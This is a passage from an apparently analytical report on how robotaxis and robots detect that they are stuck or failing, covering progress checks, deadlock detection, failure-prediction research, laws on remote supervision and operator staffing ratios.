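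Loop detection avoids this problem by ignoring the route. The software records each stretch of road the car drives, along with the direction and time. It raises an alarm if the car drives the same stretch in the same direction for a third time within, say, ten minutes. The circling car would trigger it after two full laps (200 seconds), whereas Burkland called after six. This rule also produces false alarms, because a robotaxi may circle a block on purpose while its passenger leaves a theatre.

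Applied to the invented laps, the checks give these results:

| Check | Does it catch the circling car? |
|---|---|
| 0.5 metres of movement within 10 seconds | No |
| The same, with turning also counted as progress | No |
| Average speeds close to zero | No |
| No valid path from the planner | No, if the planner keeps finding one |
| Timer that starts when the car stops | No, while it keeps moving |
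| 150 metres from the baseline within 5 minutes | Yes, after about 5 minutes |
| No new best distance to go for 5 minutes | Yes, about 5 minutes after it first reaches the closed exit |
| The same, reset at every new route | No, if it plans a new route each lap |
| Third pass along the same stretch within 10 minutes | Yes, after 200 seconds |

A driverless car could run all of these checks at once, since they need little more than a position, a clock and a map. The table therefore gives considerable support to self-diagnosis, because simple software could have detected that a car like the one in Austin was stuck well before the sixth lap. It also shows that such detection depends heavily on somebody having thought of laps beforehand.

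### Learning from past stoppages

A company could instead train a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort new cases into groups. Engineers would collect records of many stops and label each one by whether the car had needed help. For each new stop, the program would estimate the probability that the car needs help, using facts such as the length of the stop, the colour of any traffic light, and whether neighbouring vehicles are moving. Unlike a fixed time limit, a classifier can combine clues, so it would judge help less likely to be needed after forty seconds behind a bus with its doors open than after forty seconds behind an empty car.

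Waymo's patent on stationary vehicles, described earlier, applies a similar idea to the vehicles around the car. Motional describes learning after a vehicle has asked for help. When an agent draws a path round an obstacle and the path works, the company gains a tested example from which a program can learn to propose paths. Motional also suggests that an algorithm could rank requests by whether the car has a passenger, how long it has been stuck and whether it is in a traffic jam. The same facts would also help in deciding whether to send a request at all.

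A classifier trained to detect stuck cars would learn from some wrong labels. Suppose 1,000 cars got stuck, 900 of them requested help, and passengers reported another 20. The other 80 would appear in the company's records as ordinary waits, unless someone had reviewed them. A classifier trained on those records would learn to treat similar stops as normal, even though they are the ones it most needs to detect. Employees could correct this by inspecting a sample of stops that led to no request.

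### Four cars that wait for one another

Vehicles sometimes get stuck waiting for one another, and in these cases software can do more than measure time. Suppose four driverless cars reach a four-way stop together, in a country that drives on the right. In a tie, each car must give way to the one on its right. The car from the north waits for the car from the west, which waits for the car from the south. That car waits for the one from the east, which waits for the one from the north, so none of them will move even though all four are obeying the rule.

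Computer scientists call this a deadlock and detect it with a wait-for graph. Each vehicle is a point, and an arrow from one vehicle to another means that the first is waiting for the second to move:

north → west → south → east → north

Software starts at any car and follows the arrows. If they lead back to a car it has already visited, there is a cycle. If the southern car were waiting for a pedestrian instead, its arrow to the eastern car would disappear, and the queue would clear once the pedestrian crossed.

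A cycle is much better evidence that a car is stuck than a long halt is. A stationary car may still move in the next minute, but every car in a cycle is waiting for another car in it, which is a reason to expect that none will move. Software could therefore raise an alarm after a few seconds. The alarm may be wrong, however, if one of the arrows is wrong or if a human driver in the cycle loses patience and goes.

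*A-DRIVE* (Aoki and Rajkumar, 2022) presents a method for automated vehicles to detect deadlocks and get out of them without an operator. Each vehicle tracks its own state (approaching a junction, waiting, crossing, in a deadlock or yielding) rather than building a wait-for graph. While waiting or crossing, it keeps checking for a deadlock using its sensors, map and waiting time. If every vehicle has a radio, the vehicles also exchange their states and positions ten times a second.

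The vehicles then have to decide which of them backs up. One that estimates it is outside the junction gives way to one inside it. This rule handles a common fault, in which a car rolls past its stop line because its position estimate is wrong. The car still reports that it is outside, so it reverses. If both vehicles are inside, the one that can yield more easily does so. If both are outside, random numbers break the tie.

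Vehicles without radios cannot negotiate, so A-DRIVE uses waiting time as a signal. Each automated vehicle works out how long it will wait before it reverses:

waiting limit = a × cost of yielding + a small random number

The cost rises with the distance to the nearest place the vehicle could pull in, and is higher if another vehicle is behind it. The factor a converts cost into seconds. Suppose two cars meet on a single-track road. One is 60 metres from a passing place and has a car behind it, and the other is 20 metres from one and has no car behind it. If each metre adds 1 point, a following car adds 20 points and each point adds 0.1 seconds, their limits are about 8 seconds and 2 seconds. The second car reverses first, as a considerate driver would.

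Aoki and Rajkumar tested A-DRIVE in simulation, on a two-way road with one lane closed for construction. They varied the traffic from 200 to 800 vehicles an hour in each direction, and the length of the shared stretch from 10 to 100 metres. They compared A-DRIVE with a simple rule under which vehicles in the lower-priority lane always backed up. A-DRIVE gave shorter average delays. The difference was small in light traffic and larger in heavy traffic, where the simple rule forced some cars to reverse repeatedly. These results cover how quickly traffic recovers, but not how often a vehicle failed to notice a deadlock or detected one that wasn't there.

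Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *STCLocker*, provide figures on false alarms. Their program searches for traffic situations in which automated vehicles deadlock, by changing the vehicles' routes and starting times so that they reach the same spot together. To recognise a deadlock it does build a wait-for graph. It draws an arrow from one vehicle to another if two conditions hold:

- The first vehicle has been practically stationary, at less than about 0.01 metres a second, for 5 seconds.
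- The path it was about to take conflicts in space and time with the predicted path of the other.

The simulator tests used two driving systems: Roach, a single trained model, and OpenCDA, which is built from separate modules and lets vehicles communicate and cooperate. The search covered an intersection, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge, with at most about six automated vehicles. Across the four settings, it flagged an average of 65.4 deadlocks for Roach and 122.8 for OpenCDA, compared with 7.6 and 52.6 for the best of the comparison methods. Communication therefore did not prevent deadlocks, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that OpenCDA's fixed cooperation rules may work poorly in unfamiliar traffic.

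They then replaced the graph with a simple timer that flagged stuck vehicles, and people reviewed the recordings. For Roach, 68% of the graph's alarms were real deadlocks, compared with 46% of the timer's. For OpenCDA, the figures were 40% and 20%. The graph was clearly better, but most of its alarms for OpenCDA were false, even though the simulator gave the vehicles perfect information about their surroundings. A real car would have to infer other drivers' intentions from sensor data. The percentages also leave out deadlocks that neither method flagged.

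A wait-for graph detects only one way of getting stuck, in which vehicles wait for each other in a cycle. A robotaxi stuck behind a row of parked cars is waiting for vehicles that aren't waiting for anyone, so the graph has no cycle. The circling car in Austin may not have been waiting for anyone either.

### Red lights and queues

Any check based on stopping needs to take account of traffic, or ordinary driving will set it off. Suppose 1,500 of the example fleet's vehicles are on the road and each stops for more than 7 seconds 30 times an hour. A plain 7-second timer would produce:

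1,500 × 30 ÷ 70 ≈ 640 requests per assistant per hour

That is one every 6 seconds. Self-diagnosis therefore needs context to keep the number of alarms manageable. If the software correctly recognised 99% of these stops as red lights, queues and the like, and suppressed the alarm, each assistant would receive about six an hour.

The patent *Method and system for switching between local and remote guidance instructions* comes from Argo AI, a driverless-car developer that closed in 2022. In one version of the design, a vehicle asks for help after more than 7 seconds without forward progress, unless it has stopped for a traffic signal or another cause its software has confirmed, such as an emergency vehicle ahead. The vehicle can also ask before it stops if it predicts that a pedestrian or cyclist will soon block its way.

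The same context can hide a real failure. If a broken traffic light stays red, the software correctly identifies a red light and suppresses the alarm, and the car stays where it is. Argo AI's design therefore adds a longer time limit, perhaps 45 or 60 seconds, that applies in any circumstances.

The longer limit also protects against misreadings. A robotaxi that mistakes parked cars for a queue would suppress the 7-second alarm but still ask for help after a minute. However, the limit would produce more needless requests. If each of the 1,500 vehicles had one genuine halt of over a minute each hour, every assistant would receive about 21 extra requests an hour, or one every three minutes. In a power cut, cars waiting at dark junctions across the city would start to reach the limit at about the same time.

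Another advantage of on-board diagnosis, in Argo AI's patent, is that the software can identify which of its own rules is keeping the car in place. For example, a car in a dense crowd may be unable to move because it must keep a certain distance from every pedestrian. After it asks for help, an operator can let it roughly halve that distance while driving more slowly. The car returns to its normal settings if it stops receiving regular messages confirming that the connection works.

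A request for help is useful only if the response gets the vehicle moving again. *Route Traversal Using Remote Vehicle Assistance* (2025), a patent application, describes a vehicle that stops safely, asks for help and receives a new path in segments. It drives a segment only if it expects to stop safely at the end. If it then remains stationary for a set time because the next segment is unsafe, it can send another request. Without this second request, a vehicle could report being stuck, move 20 metres and get stuck again without reporting it.

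### Laws that rely on the vehicle to speak up

Lawmakers have divided the work in much the same way. UN Regulation No. 157, the first UN regulation on automated driving, covers cars that keep their lane automatically with a driver on board. The system must recognise every situation in which it needs to hand back control, and must alert the driver. If the driver does not respond, the car must stop itself. A driverless vehicle has no driver on board to alert, so rules for such vehicles involve a remote person.

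The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets approval rules for fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it requires the driving system to recognise the limits of its design conditions and detect when those conditions no longer hold. When the vehicle reaches a limit, it must enter a minimal risk condition and warn its remote operator, if it has one.

Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires every driverless vehicle to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the driving system or approve a manoeuvre from a distance. The vehicle must be able to drive without the supervisor's constant monitoring, recognise its own limits and report any impairment of its functions without delay. If it could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, for example by crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must stop, suggest possible manoeuvres and send the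 supervisor the data needed to choose. The supervisor's duty to assess a manoeuvre begins when the vehicle signals that it needs one.

These duties depend on limits, faults and traffic rules, and under all three laws the driving system itself has to recognise when one of them applies. The software in a car circling a car park may detect none of these conditions.

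## Can a driving system recognise what it cannot handle?

A progress check raises an alarm only after a car has made no progress for a set time. That may be soon enough for a car circling a car park, but a car heading towards wet concrete needs advice before it gets there. To ask for it in time, the software has to recognise that it cannot handle the situation, and opinions differ on how well it can do this.

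Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, argues that many robotaxi incidents happen because the car did not detect that it needed a person's help. He says machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it fails to recognise as outside its training, so he puts "ultra-reliable detection" of such situations first on his list of unsolved problems.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) quotes SAE's standard definition of remote assistance, in which a person helps when the driving system "encounters a situation it cannot manage". The definition leaves open whether the system recognises such a situation.

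Some evidence supports Koopman. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) discusses incidents in which automated vehicles failed. In many of them, first responders had to get remote assistance for the vehicle or disable its self-driving by hand. But a collection of incidents leaves out the cases in which a car requested help in time, so it cannot show how often the software fails to do so.

### Measuring the software's own doubt

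The simplest detectors use the driving software's own uncertainty. One sign is a close score, as when a neural network rates an object 55% traffic cone and 45% pedestrian. Such scores are often overconfident, so engineers also look at how much the answer varies. They can run one network several times on the same picture, switching off a different random set of its internal units each time (dropout), or run several separately trained networks (an ensemble). If five networks put a barrier at 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres, the software can treat the distance as fairly certain, but if they put it at 8, 14, 20, 31 and 40, it should slow down and perhaps ask for help.

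Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) tested dropout and ensembles on a robot that estimates distances from camera images. Before calibration, which adjusts the scores to match observed errors, both methods predicted almost no failures. Dropout also flagged parts of the scene where the distance estimates were consistently right.

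### Recognising unfamiliar situations

Out-of-distribution detection tests whether a situation resembles the training data. A network converts each picture into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. A picture whose numbers are far from those of every training example counts as unfamiliar.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) uses a less direct test. The detector feeds an embedding from the robot's policy (the learned program that turns what the robot senses into actions) into two networks. One has random settings that never change, and the other learns to copy its output on a few successful runs. The copy is less accurate in unfamiliar scenes, so a large copying error over a short period triggers an alarm. The method needs no examples of failure.

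But unfamiliar situations are often harmless. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) tested simulated robots on closing boxes whose sizes differed from those in training. The robots succeeded in 41% of these runs, but three detectors based on embeddings flagged every successful run as a failure. A robotaxi with a detector like that might ask for help whenever it saw a bus in new colours. It might also fail to flag the Austin car park, where the cones, lanes and entrance were all ordinary and the problem was their combination.

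Detecting unfamiliar situations also has a theoretical limit. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) examines methods that learn only from familiar examples. It defines detection as learnable if a method's expected error approaches the lowest possible for any detector of the chosen type as the number of examples grows. This must hold for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data in a stated class.

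Let α be the share of unfamiliar situations, and let E and U be a detector's error rates on familiar and unfamiliar ones. A necessary condition for learning is then:

lowest value of [(1 − α)E + αU] = (1 − α) × (lowest E) + α × (lowest U)

Suppose the same scene, some cones beside a parked lorry, occurs in both the familiar and the unfamiliar data. A detector that labels everything familiar makes no errors on the familiar data, and one that labels everything unfamiliar makes none on the unfamiliar data, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. No single detector can label the scene correctly in both, so the left-hand side is above zero and the condition fails. The best label for the scene depends on how common unfamiliar situations are, which a detector can't learn from familiar examples alone.

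Removing the overlap does not always help. Fang and colleagues prove that learning still fails for detectors of limited complexity if every input could count as unfamiliar under some detector and there is no cap on how many inputs a detector may accept as familiar. Roughly, a finite set of examples always leaves gaps, and when a new scene falls into one, the examples cannot show whether it is a normal variation or something new.

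These theorems assume that the training data contains nothing unfamiliar and that a detector must succeed across a very broad class of possible worlds. Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable under narrower conditions, such as when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in content and style, but they conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a more optimistic result: detection is learnable if some minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar data. Without further assumptions, though, no fixed number of examples is enough in every case, so a company could not say in advance how many miles of driving data its detector would need.

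A robotaxi company is better placed than the learner in these theorems because it has records of past failures and its detector has to work only in a few cities rather than in every possible world. But the theorems rule out a general guarantee based only on ordinary driving, so a company that claims its detector is reliable has to show it by testing.

### Learning from past failures

Another approach, which researchers call introspection, trains a second model to predict where the first will fail. *Introspective Perception* (2016) argued that every perception system needs such a check, and that predicting failures directly from raw sensor data works better than relying on the first model's uncertainty. *IVOA* (2019) points out that the second model doesn't need any information about how the first one works. It needs only examples of sensor input, each labelled with whether the first model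 got it right.

*Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) applied the idea to about 150,000 video sequences from a car in Switzerland. The researchers split the data into three equal parts, one to train a driving model, one to train the failure predictor and one to test both. The predictor needed its own data because a model does unrealistically well on the examples it learned from.

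A failure here meant that the model's steering or speed would differ too much from the human driver's at some point in the next two seconds. The strictest limits on that difference were 5 degrees of steering and 2 km/h, and the loosest were 10 degrees and 5 km/h. Hecker and colleagues then supposed that a person drove for a fixed share of the time, and compared handovers chosen by the predictor with handovers at regular intervals. When the person drove 10% of the time, the predictor's advantage in what they call safety was 6.9% under the strictest limits and 52.5% under the loosest. When the person drove 25% of the time, the advantage was 19.0% under the strictest limits and 153.7% under the loosest. The predictor also clearly outperformed dropout.

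The driving model never controlled the car in this experiment, and it could differ from the human driver without being wrong. Many of the failures happened at junctions, partly because the model was not given a route and could not predict which way the driver would turn.

Researchers in Munich later used cars that did drive themselves. In *Introspective Black Box Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2020) studied disengagements, when the automated system hands control to the driver or the driver takes it. Their program predicted disengagements in data from BMW research vehicles up to seven seconds ahead with over 80% accuracy, using only the car's state, such as its movements, and the number of objects the car had detected. In *Trajectory-Based Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, Hofbauer instead looked for patterns in the paths the cars planned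 before more than 2,600 disengagements, and improved on comparable methods by over 3%.

*Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion* (2022) added camera images, which helped identify difficult places, such as crowded junctions, several seconds early. On 14 hours of automated driving, accuracy rose above 85% for predictions made seven seconds ahead, with a false-positive rate of 20%. eeNews Europe's *Early warning system for self-driving cars* confirms that the BMW cars were on public roads, so this is some of the most realistic evidence available.

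A false-positive rate of 20% may be tolerable for a driver on board, who can glance up and carry on. It would overwhelm an operations centre. Suppose the detector judged each of 1,500 vehicles on the road every 7 seconds, or about 514 times an hour. With the example fleet's 70 assistants, that would produce:

1,500 × 514 × 0.2 ÷ 70 ≈ 2,200 false alarms per assistant per hour

Many of these alarms would be repeats, because a car in a crowded junction would set off several in a row. Limiting the total to 20 alarms per assistant per hour would still require a false-positive rate of about 0.2%, a hundredth of the measured figure.

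The training labels are unreliable here too. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that disengagement records contain errors because human supervisors sometimes take over needlessly and sometimes fail to take over when they should.

Serious failures are also rare. *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021) treats learning to predict them directly from images as impractical because it would take too much data. Instead, one model learns to predict perception errors, which are much more common, and another estimates how likely those errors are to make the robot fail. This works only for failures that begin with a perception error, so it would not help a car that sees every cone correctly but still cannot find the way out.

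### Checking a robot's actions and its progress

The detectors described so far mostly assess the scene or how the software interprets it. Agia and colleagues instead monitor a learned policy's actions, using a combined pair of checks called Sentinel.

The first check looks for erratic behaviour. Many robot policies plan several steps ahead, carry out the first few and then plan again. If a policy plans 16 steps and carries out 8, the last 8 steps of one plan cover the same moments as the first 8 of the next. When the policy is working well, both plans should have similar actions for those moments. Because a good policy might pass an obstacle on either side, the check draws many sample plans each time and measures how far the two sets differ over the shared steps. It adds up these differences during the run and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a limit that 95% of successful runs stay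 below. About 5% of successful runs of the same kind should therefore cause a false alarm, but there is no guarantee of how many failures the check will catch.

A policy can also be consistent while it puts an object in the wrong place or stands still. The second check therefore uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to classify the run as fine or failing, based on a video of the run so far, a description of the task, the time elapsed and the time limit. GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to respond, which Agia and colleagues consider acceptable because a lack of progress is rarely urgent.

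They tested the checks on simulated robots closing a box and on a real robot pushing a chair:

| Detector | Simulation: failures caught | Simulation: successes flagged | Real robot: failures caught | Real robot: successes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the policy's outputs (baseline) | 26% | 4% | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Consistency check | 99% | 6% | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Video check | 77% | 9% | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
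| Both checks together | 100% | 13% | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Most of the simulated failures in the table were erratic, the kind the consistency check is suited to detect. In other simulations, designed mainly to produce failures of progress, the consistency check caught only 44% of failures. The two checks together caught 93%, with a 7% increase in false alarms. When GPT-4o received a single image instead of video, it flagged every run in the box task, including the successful ones.

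The circling car in Austin resembles the failures that the consistency check missed. Its plan may have been much the same on every lap, so a monitor would also have needed to measure progress on the task. Progress is harder to judge in a taxi ride than in pushing a chair, though, because traffic can delay a car that is doing nothing wrong. Ten failures is also a very small sample, since a detector that caught only 74% of failures would still have about a one in twenty chance of catching all ten.

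Newer work focuses on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. *SAFE* (2025) addresses failure detection for these models across several tasks. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses an alarm threshold that changes during the run, because scores vary from stage to stage even when nothing is wrong. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) raises an alarm if either of two detectors does, and includes tests on six real-world tasks. Combining detectors this way catches more failures but also adds false alarms. For example, if two independent detectors each miss 20% of failures and flag 5% of successes, together they miss 4% of failures and flag almost 10% of successes.

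A system that can identify its failures on familiar tasks may not be able to do so on new ones. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) trained a probe, a small model that reads the internal signals of a robot's control model, to identify the type of failure. On real robots, the probe was right 54% to 57% of the time for tasks it had seen in training, but only 13% to 22% of the time for unseen tasks, where random guessing would score 20%. These figures don't measure how often the probe detected that something was wrong, which is easier than identifying the type of failure. But a remote assistant would get little help from the probe's diagnosis in a new situation.

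### Learned driving policies in simulation

Driving software is moving towards similar large networks, and researchers have begun to test monitors for them, mostly in simulation. In *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026) built a probe that reads a driving policy's internal signals about other road users, the car's own motion and the map. They tested it with three policies on 220 simulated routes, keeping 44 for the final test.

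For the DriveTransformer policy, the probe had a 0.833 chance of giving a higher risk score to a moment shortly before a failure than to an ordinary moment, where guessing would score 0.5. A baseline that measures changes in recent plans and controls scored 0.715. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of ordinary moments, however, the probe warned of 49.7% of failures and the baseline warned of 50.5%. The simulator runs at 20 steps a second, so 5% amounts to about one false alarm per second of ordinary driving, although in practice the alarms would come in clusters. Liang and colleagues also chose this threshold on the test routes, which tends to make results look better than they are.

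A warning of two seconds at most could help a car brake, but it leaves no time for anyone to advise the car. Koopman estimates that a person who has to step in when a situation is already going wrong may need 45 seconds or a minute to understand it. The car would have to make itself safe before asking for advice. Liang and colleagues trained the probe to predict collisions, traffic-light and stop-sign violations, and departures from the route. They did not train it to predict when the car would be blocked, although the simulator can end a run for that reason.

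Some driving models also write a short explanation of each manoeuvre, which a monitor can compare with the planned path. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) collected 150 explanations and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, an open Nvidia model, in simulated scenes reconstructed from real drives. They judged a third of the explanations unreliable, usually because the scene did not support them. Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match their paths. Seven of those 26 paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the other 74, so a mismatch is a useful warning sign.

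Yu and colleagues then had language models look for mismatches automatically. With lane information added, the models scored between 0.65 and 0.82 on a measure that combines missed mismatches and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. They still raised many false alarms. The method can also miss a stuck car that keeps circling and explains that it is following the lane, because the explanation matches what the car is doing on every lap. Explanations that cited the intended route were among the least reliable, at 11 out of 25.

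A monitor that checks driving commands against the purpose of the trip can catch faults that a safety monitor misses. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) gave a simulated car faulty high-level commands. A safety shield that limited only dangerous driving detected none of them. A monitor that checked the commands against the mission detected 89%, give or take 10 points, and raised the share of successful missions from 28% to 75%. The result supports the distinction between driving safely and making progress on the trip, though the test was small, at 36 runs per method, and the researchers created the faults themselves.

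### How readily a car should ask

Even a good estimate of trouble does not settle when to send a request. Let p be the probability that the car needs help, L the cost of leaving it without help and c the cost of a request. The car should ask if:

p × L > c

Suppose a stuck car blocks a road for 60 minutes if nobody helps, a request takes one minute of an assistant's time, and all minutes count equally. The car should then request help whenever the chance that it is stuck is above 1 in 60, or about 1.7%. If managers want fewer requests and the engineers respond by treating each one as if it took ten minutes, the threshold rises to 1 in 6. A car with a 5% chance of being stuck then does not request help, although its software is just as good at recognising trouble as before.

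Koopman warns that counting requests for help is counterproductive if there is pressure to reduce them. The drop in requests per mile that Waymo reported to Senator Markey could therefore reflect a higher threshold for requesting help rather than better driving.

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) replaces fixed thresholds with a request policy trained on records of past missions, so that the robot asks for help when it cannot progress alone and a person is likely to be useful. This could avoid some pointless calls, provided the records do not mark every request as something to minimise.

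The best reply to Koopman is that his standard of ultra-reliability is too strict for this purpose. A detector is worth having if it does better than the car would without it and raises no more false alarms than the assistants can handle. If it catches half of the cases that would otherwise go unreported, it halves the number left for somebody else to find. Hecker and colleagues' comparison with regular handovers follows the same logic, and the imperfect predictor did better. This reply is persuasive for a car that is merely stuck, since a progress check can catch some of what the detector misses, but it is much weaker for a car about to hit someone, which is also among Koopman's concerns.

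Detectors can also improve as a fleet drives. In a Technical University of Munich (2021) article on the BMW research, Christopher Kuhn explains that every potentially critical situation on a test drive becomes a new training example. Storing these examples centrally lets each car learn from the whole fleet's experience. According to the same article, however, the system can recognise only situations of a kind it has seen before. The first car to meet a new kind of dead end therefore gains little from the fleet's data, and later cars gain only if somebody noticed that the first one was stuck.

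## The case for operators who watch the fleet

Operators who monitor the fleet can, in principle, find stuck vehicles that self-diagnosis misses, because somebody outside a vehicle may see a dead end that its software has not recognised. Human attention limits how well this works, since operators have to watch many vehicles over many uneventful hours.

### What a person outside the vehicle adds

A person does not share the software's faults. Take the invented check from earlier, which missed 52.5% of stuck situations because half of them began with a misreading that blinded it. Add an operator who overlooks 40% of the vehicles that the check misses, for reasons unrelated to the software. Together they would miss:

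52.5% × 40% = 21%

This operator is not especially good, yet the miss rate falls by more than half.

The benefit depends on what the operator looks at. In a camera picture, a row of parked cars has empty driver's seats and no brake lights. On a display built from the car's own interpretation of the scene, the same row might simply appear as a queue. An operator who saw only that display would make the same mistake as the car, and the combined miss rate would be:

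(0.5 × 100%) + (0.5 × 5% × 40%) = 51%

People can also know things that no sensor on the car records. *Concepts of Operations for Autonomous Vehicle Dispatch Operations* (Cummings, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes how navigation apps sent drivers towards roads closed by the Thomas Fire in Southern California, because the apps detected little traffic there. The Los Angeles police had to warn people not to use them. An operator who has heard about a fire or a street festival can predict that a car heading for it will get stuck. An operator can also compare vehicles. One robotaxi standing in a side street is probably waiting for something, but five there suggest that the street is closed.

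But remote operators also make mistakes. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a Waymo car that ran a red light in January 2024 because a remote operator had given it an incorrect command. A moped rider with a green light fell, though nobody reported an injury. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out after an assistant gave the car wrong information. Both assistants were giving advice rather than watching for trouble, but an operator who steps in unasked could make the same kind of error with a car that was doing fine. The Markey report also notes that half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas, which may limit the local knowledge they can add.

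### Who wants people to watch

The clearest advocate is Jing Feng, a psychologist at North Carolina State University who studies attention and driving. In NC State's *How a New System Could Help the Remote Drivers* (2026), she says remote operators' work is largely reactive, since they generally wait for the vehicle to alert them. She and her colleagues propose giving operators more information and having them monitor vehicles more closely so that they can anticipate problems. The researchers expect faster responses and fewer bad decisions. They have not yet tested the approach with operators overseeing several vehicles, which Feng says is the next step.

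Missy Cummings is often cited on the same side. She is a former Navy fighter pilot who, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility*, was one of the first researchers to study how people supervise drones remotely. In a 2020 report, she, Li and colleagues expected driverless fleets to need remote monitoring from an operations centre. After the San Francisco blackout, she argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the whole point of remote operations is "for humans to be there when the system is not responsive". She asked for federal regulation, backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, and extra permits for large fleets, but not for somebody to watch every car.

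Koopman does not ask for that either, but his *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* draws the most useful distinction, between a "supervisor" and a "decider". A supervisor monitors the vehicle and is responsible for "intervening when needed, even if the vehicle does not ask for help", while a decider answers questions and need not monitor anything between them. Most remote assistants are deciders by this definition. Koopman's recommendations to US states cover driving licences, training records, logs of who advised which vehicle, a requirement that remote staff work in a specified jurisdiction, and manufacturer liability. He would prefer either the computer or a qualified human driver to be fully in charge at any moment. Where neither the computer nor a remote driver can do the job, he wants a safety driver in the vehicle.

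Both critics therefore support parts of the case for monitoring, but neither has endorsed having staff watch a whole fleet for vehicles that are stuck and have not asked for help.

### One vehicle, several vehicles or a dashboard

Companies have tried quite different kinds of monitoring. In the most demanding kind, a remote operator watches a single vehicle for its whole trip, much as a safety driver would from the front seat. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Far and Away* describes a shuttle at Texas A&M University that replaced its on-board safety driver with a remote operator. This gives the vehicle plenty of attention but saves little labour.

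Other operators watch several vehicles at once, switching between camera views. Chinese companies have worked this way, under a rule that long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles. A reader commenting on one of Koopman's essays repeated a claim from a webinar that Chinese companies now assign more than ten vehicles to each supervisor. This is hearsay, but costs would push any company in that direction.

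A third arrangement is a dashboard that shows the whole fleet's status, with pictures available on demand. Motional's *Controlling the Fleet* (2024) describes one in Las Vegas in detail. A large screen at the front of the command centre shows every active robotaxi. A specialist can switch between vehicles from his desk and check tyre pressure, seat belts, sensors and battery charge. The dashboard also shows each car's position, destination and route, and the on-board cameras give context if a car gets stuck.

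Those three pieces of data would be enough to spot a car doing laps, if somebody looked at the right car or if software compared them. Motional does not describe such a comparison. Much of the data its staff monitor concerns the vehicle's condition, such as tyre pressure, which can be normal while a car is circling. The company appears to combine this dashboard with the event-driven assistance described in its letter to Markey. According to Markey's office, Motional's cars typically run with a supervisor on board, so the dashboard has not been the only safeguard.

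Tesla is harder to classify because accounts of what its remote staff do differ. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that staff in Austin monitor the fleet and intervene if vehicles get stuck, though it warns that the details are unclear. Tesla told Markey that its staff watch the queue of help requests.

MITRE's *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned* (2025) lists performance monitoring as a separate element of an operations centre, alongside remote assistance, incident response and staffing ratios. This separation is sensible, because a company can have an excellent team for answering requests for help but nobody whose job is to notice when a stuck vehicle hasn't sent one.

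### Duties to watch in China, Japan and the United Kingdom

In December 2023, China's Ministry of Transport published guidelines that let fully driverless taxis rely on remote safety operators in designated areas, with the city government's consent, if there was at least one operator for every three vehicles. Human Progress, in *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, attributes the ratio to worries about road safety and taxi drivers' jobs, and reports that the requirement has since loosened. An inspector can easily check such a ratio, but it does not ensure that anybody is paying attention.

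Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has allowed driverless services that hold a permit. The company must place a supervisor either on board or at remote monitoring equipment. A remote supervisor must keep checking that the equipment works and must end the automated trip immediately if it does not. This rule guards against losing sight of a vehicle, but it less clearly requires the supervisor to notice that a vehicle in plain view has stopped making progress. The Act itself sets no maximum number of vehicles per supervisor.

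The British approach comes closest to covering a silently stuck vehicle. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators, who take general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems on journeys with nobody in charge on board. An operator therefore could not easily excuse itself by saying that the car never sent an alert. However, the Act leaves the details to regulations, and a company might meet the duty with software rather than with people at screens. Bogg and Birrell explain that many vehicles in Britain still carry a safety operator, whom the industry expects to move to a remote centre in the longer term.

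In the United States, Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance at all.

### How many vehicles one person can look after

Robotics researchers use a simple formula for this, called fan-out. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back up. Then:

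fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Suppose a robotaxi drives for 42 minutes on average before it needs help, and helping it takes one minute. While it drives, the operator has time to help 42 others, so one operator can handle 43 vehicles, a fan-out of 43. These numbers are invented to match the example fleet, but they show that 43 vehicles per person is not absurd in itself.

The formula assumes that vehicles need help one at a time and that the operator knows immediately when one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped both assumptions by adding waiting time:

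fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

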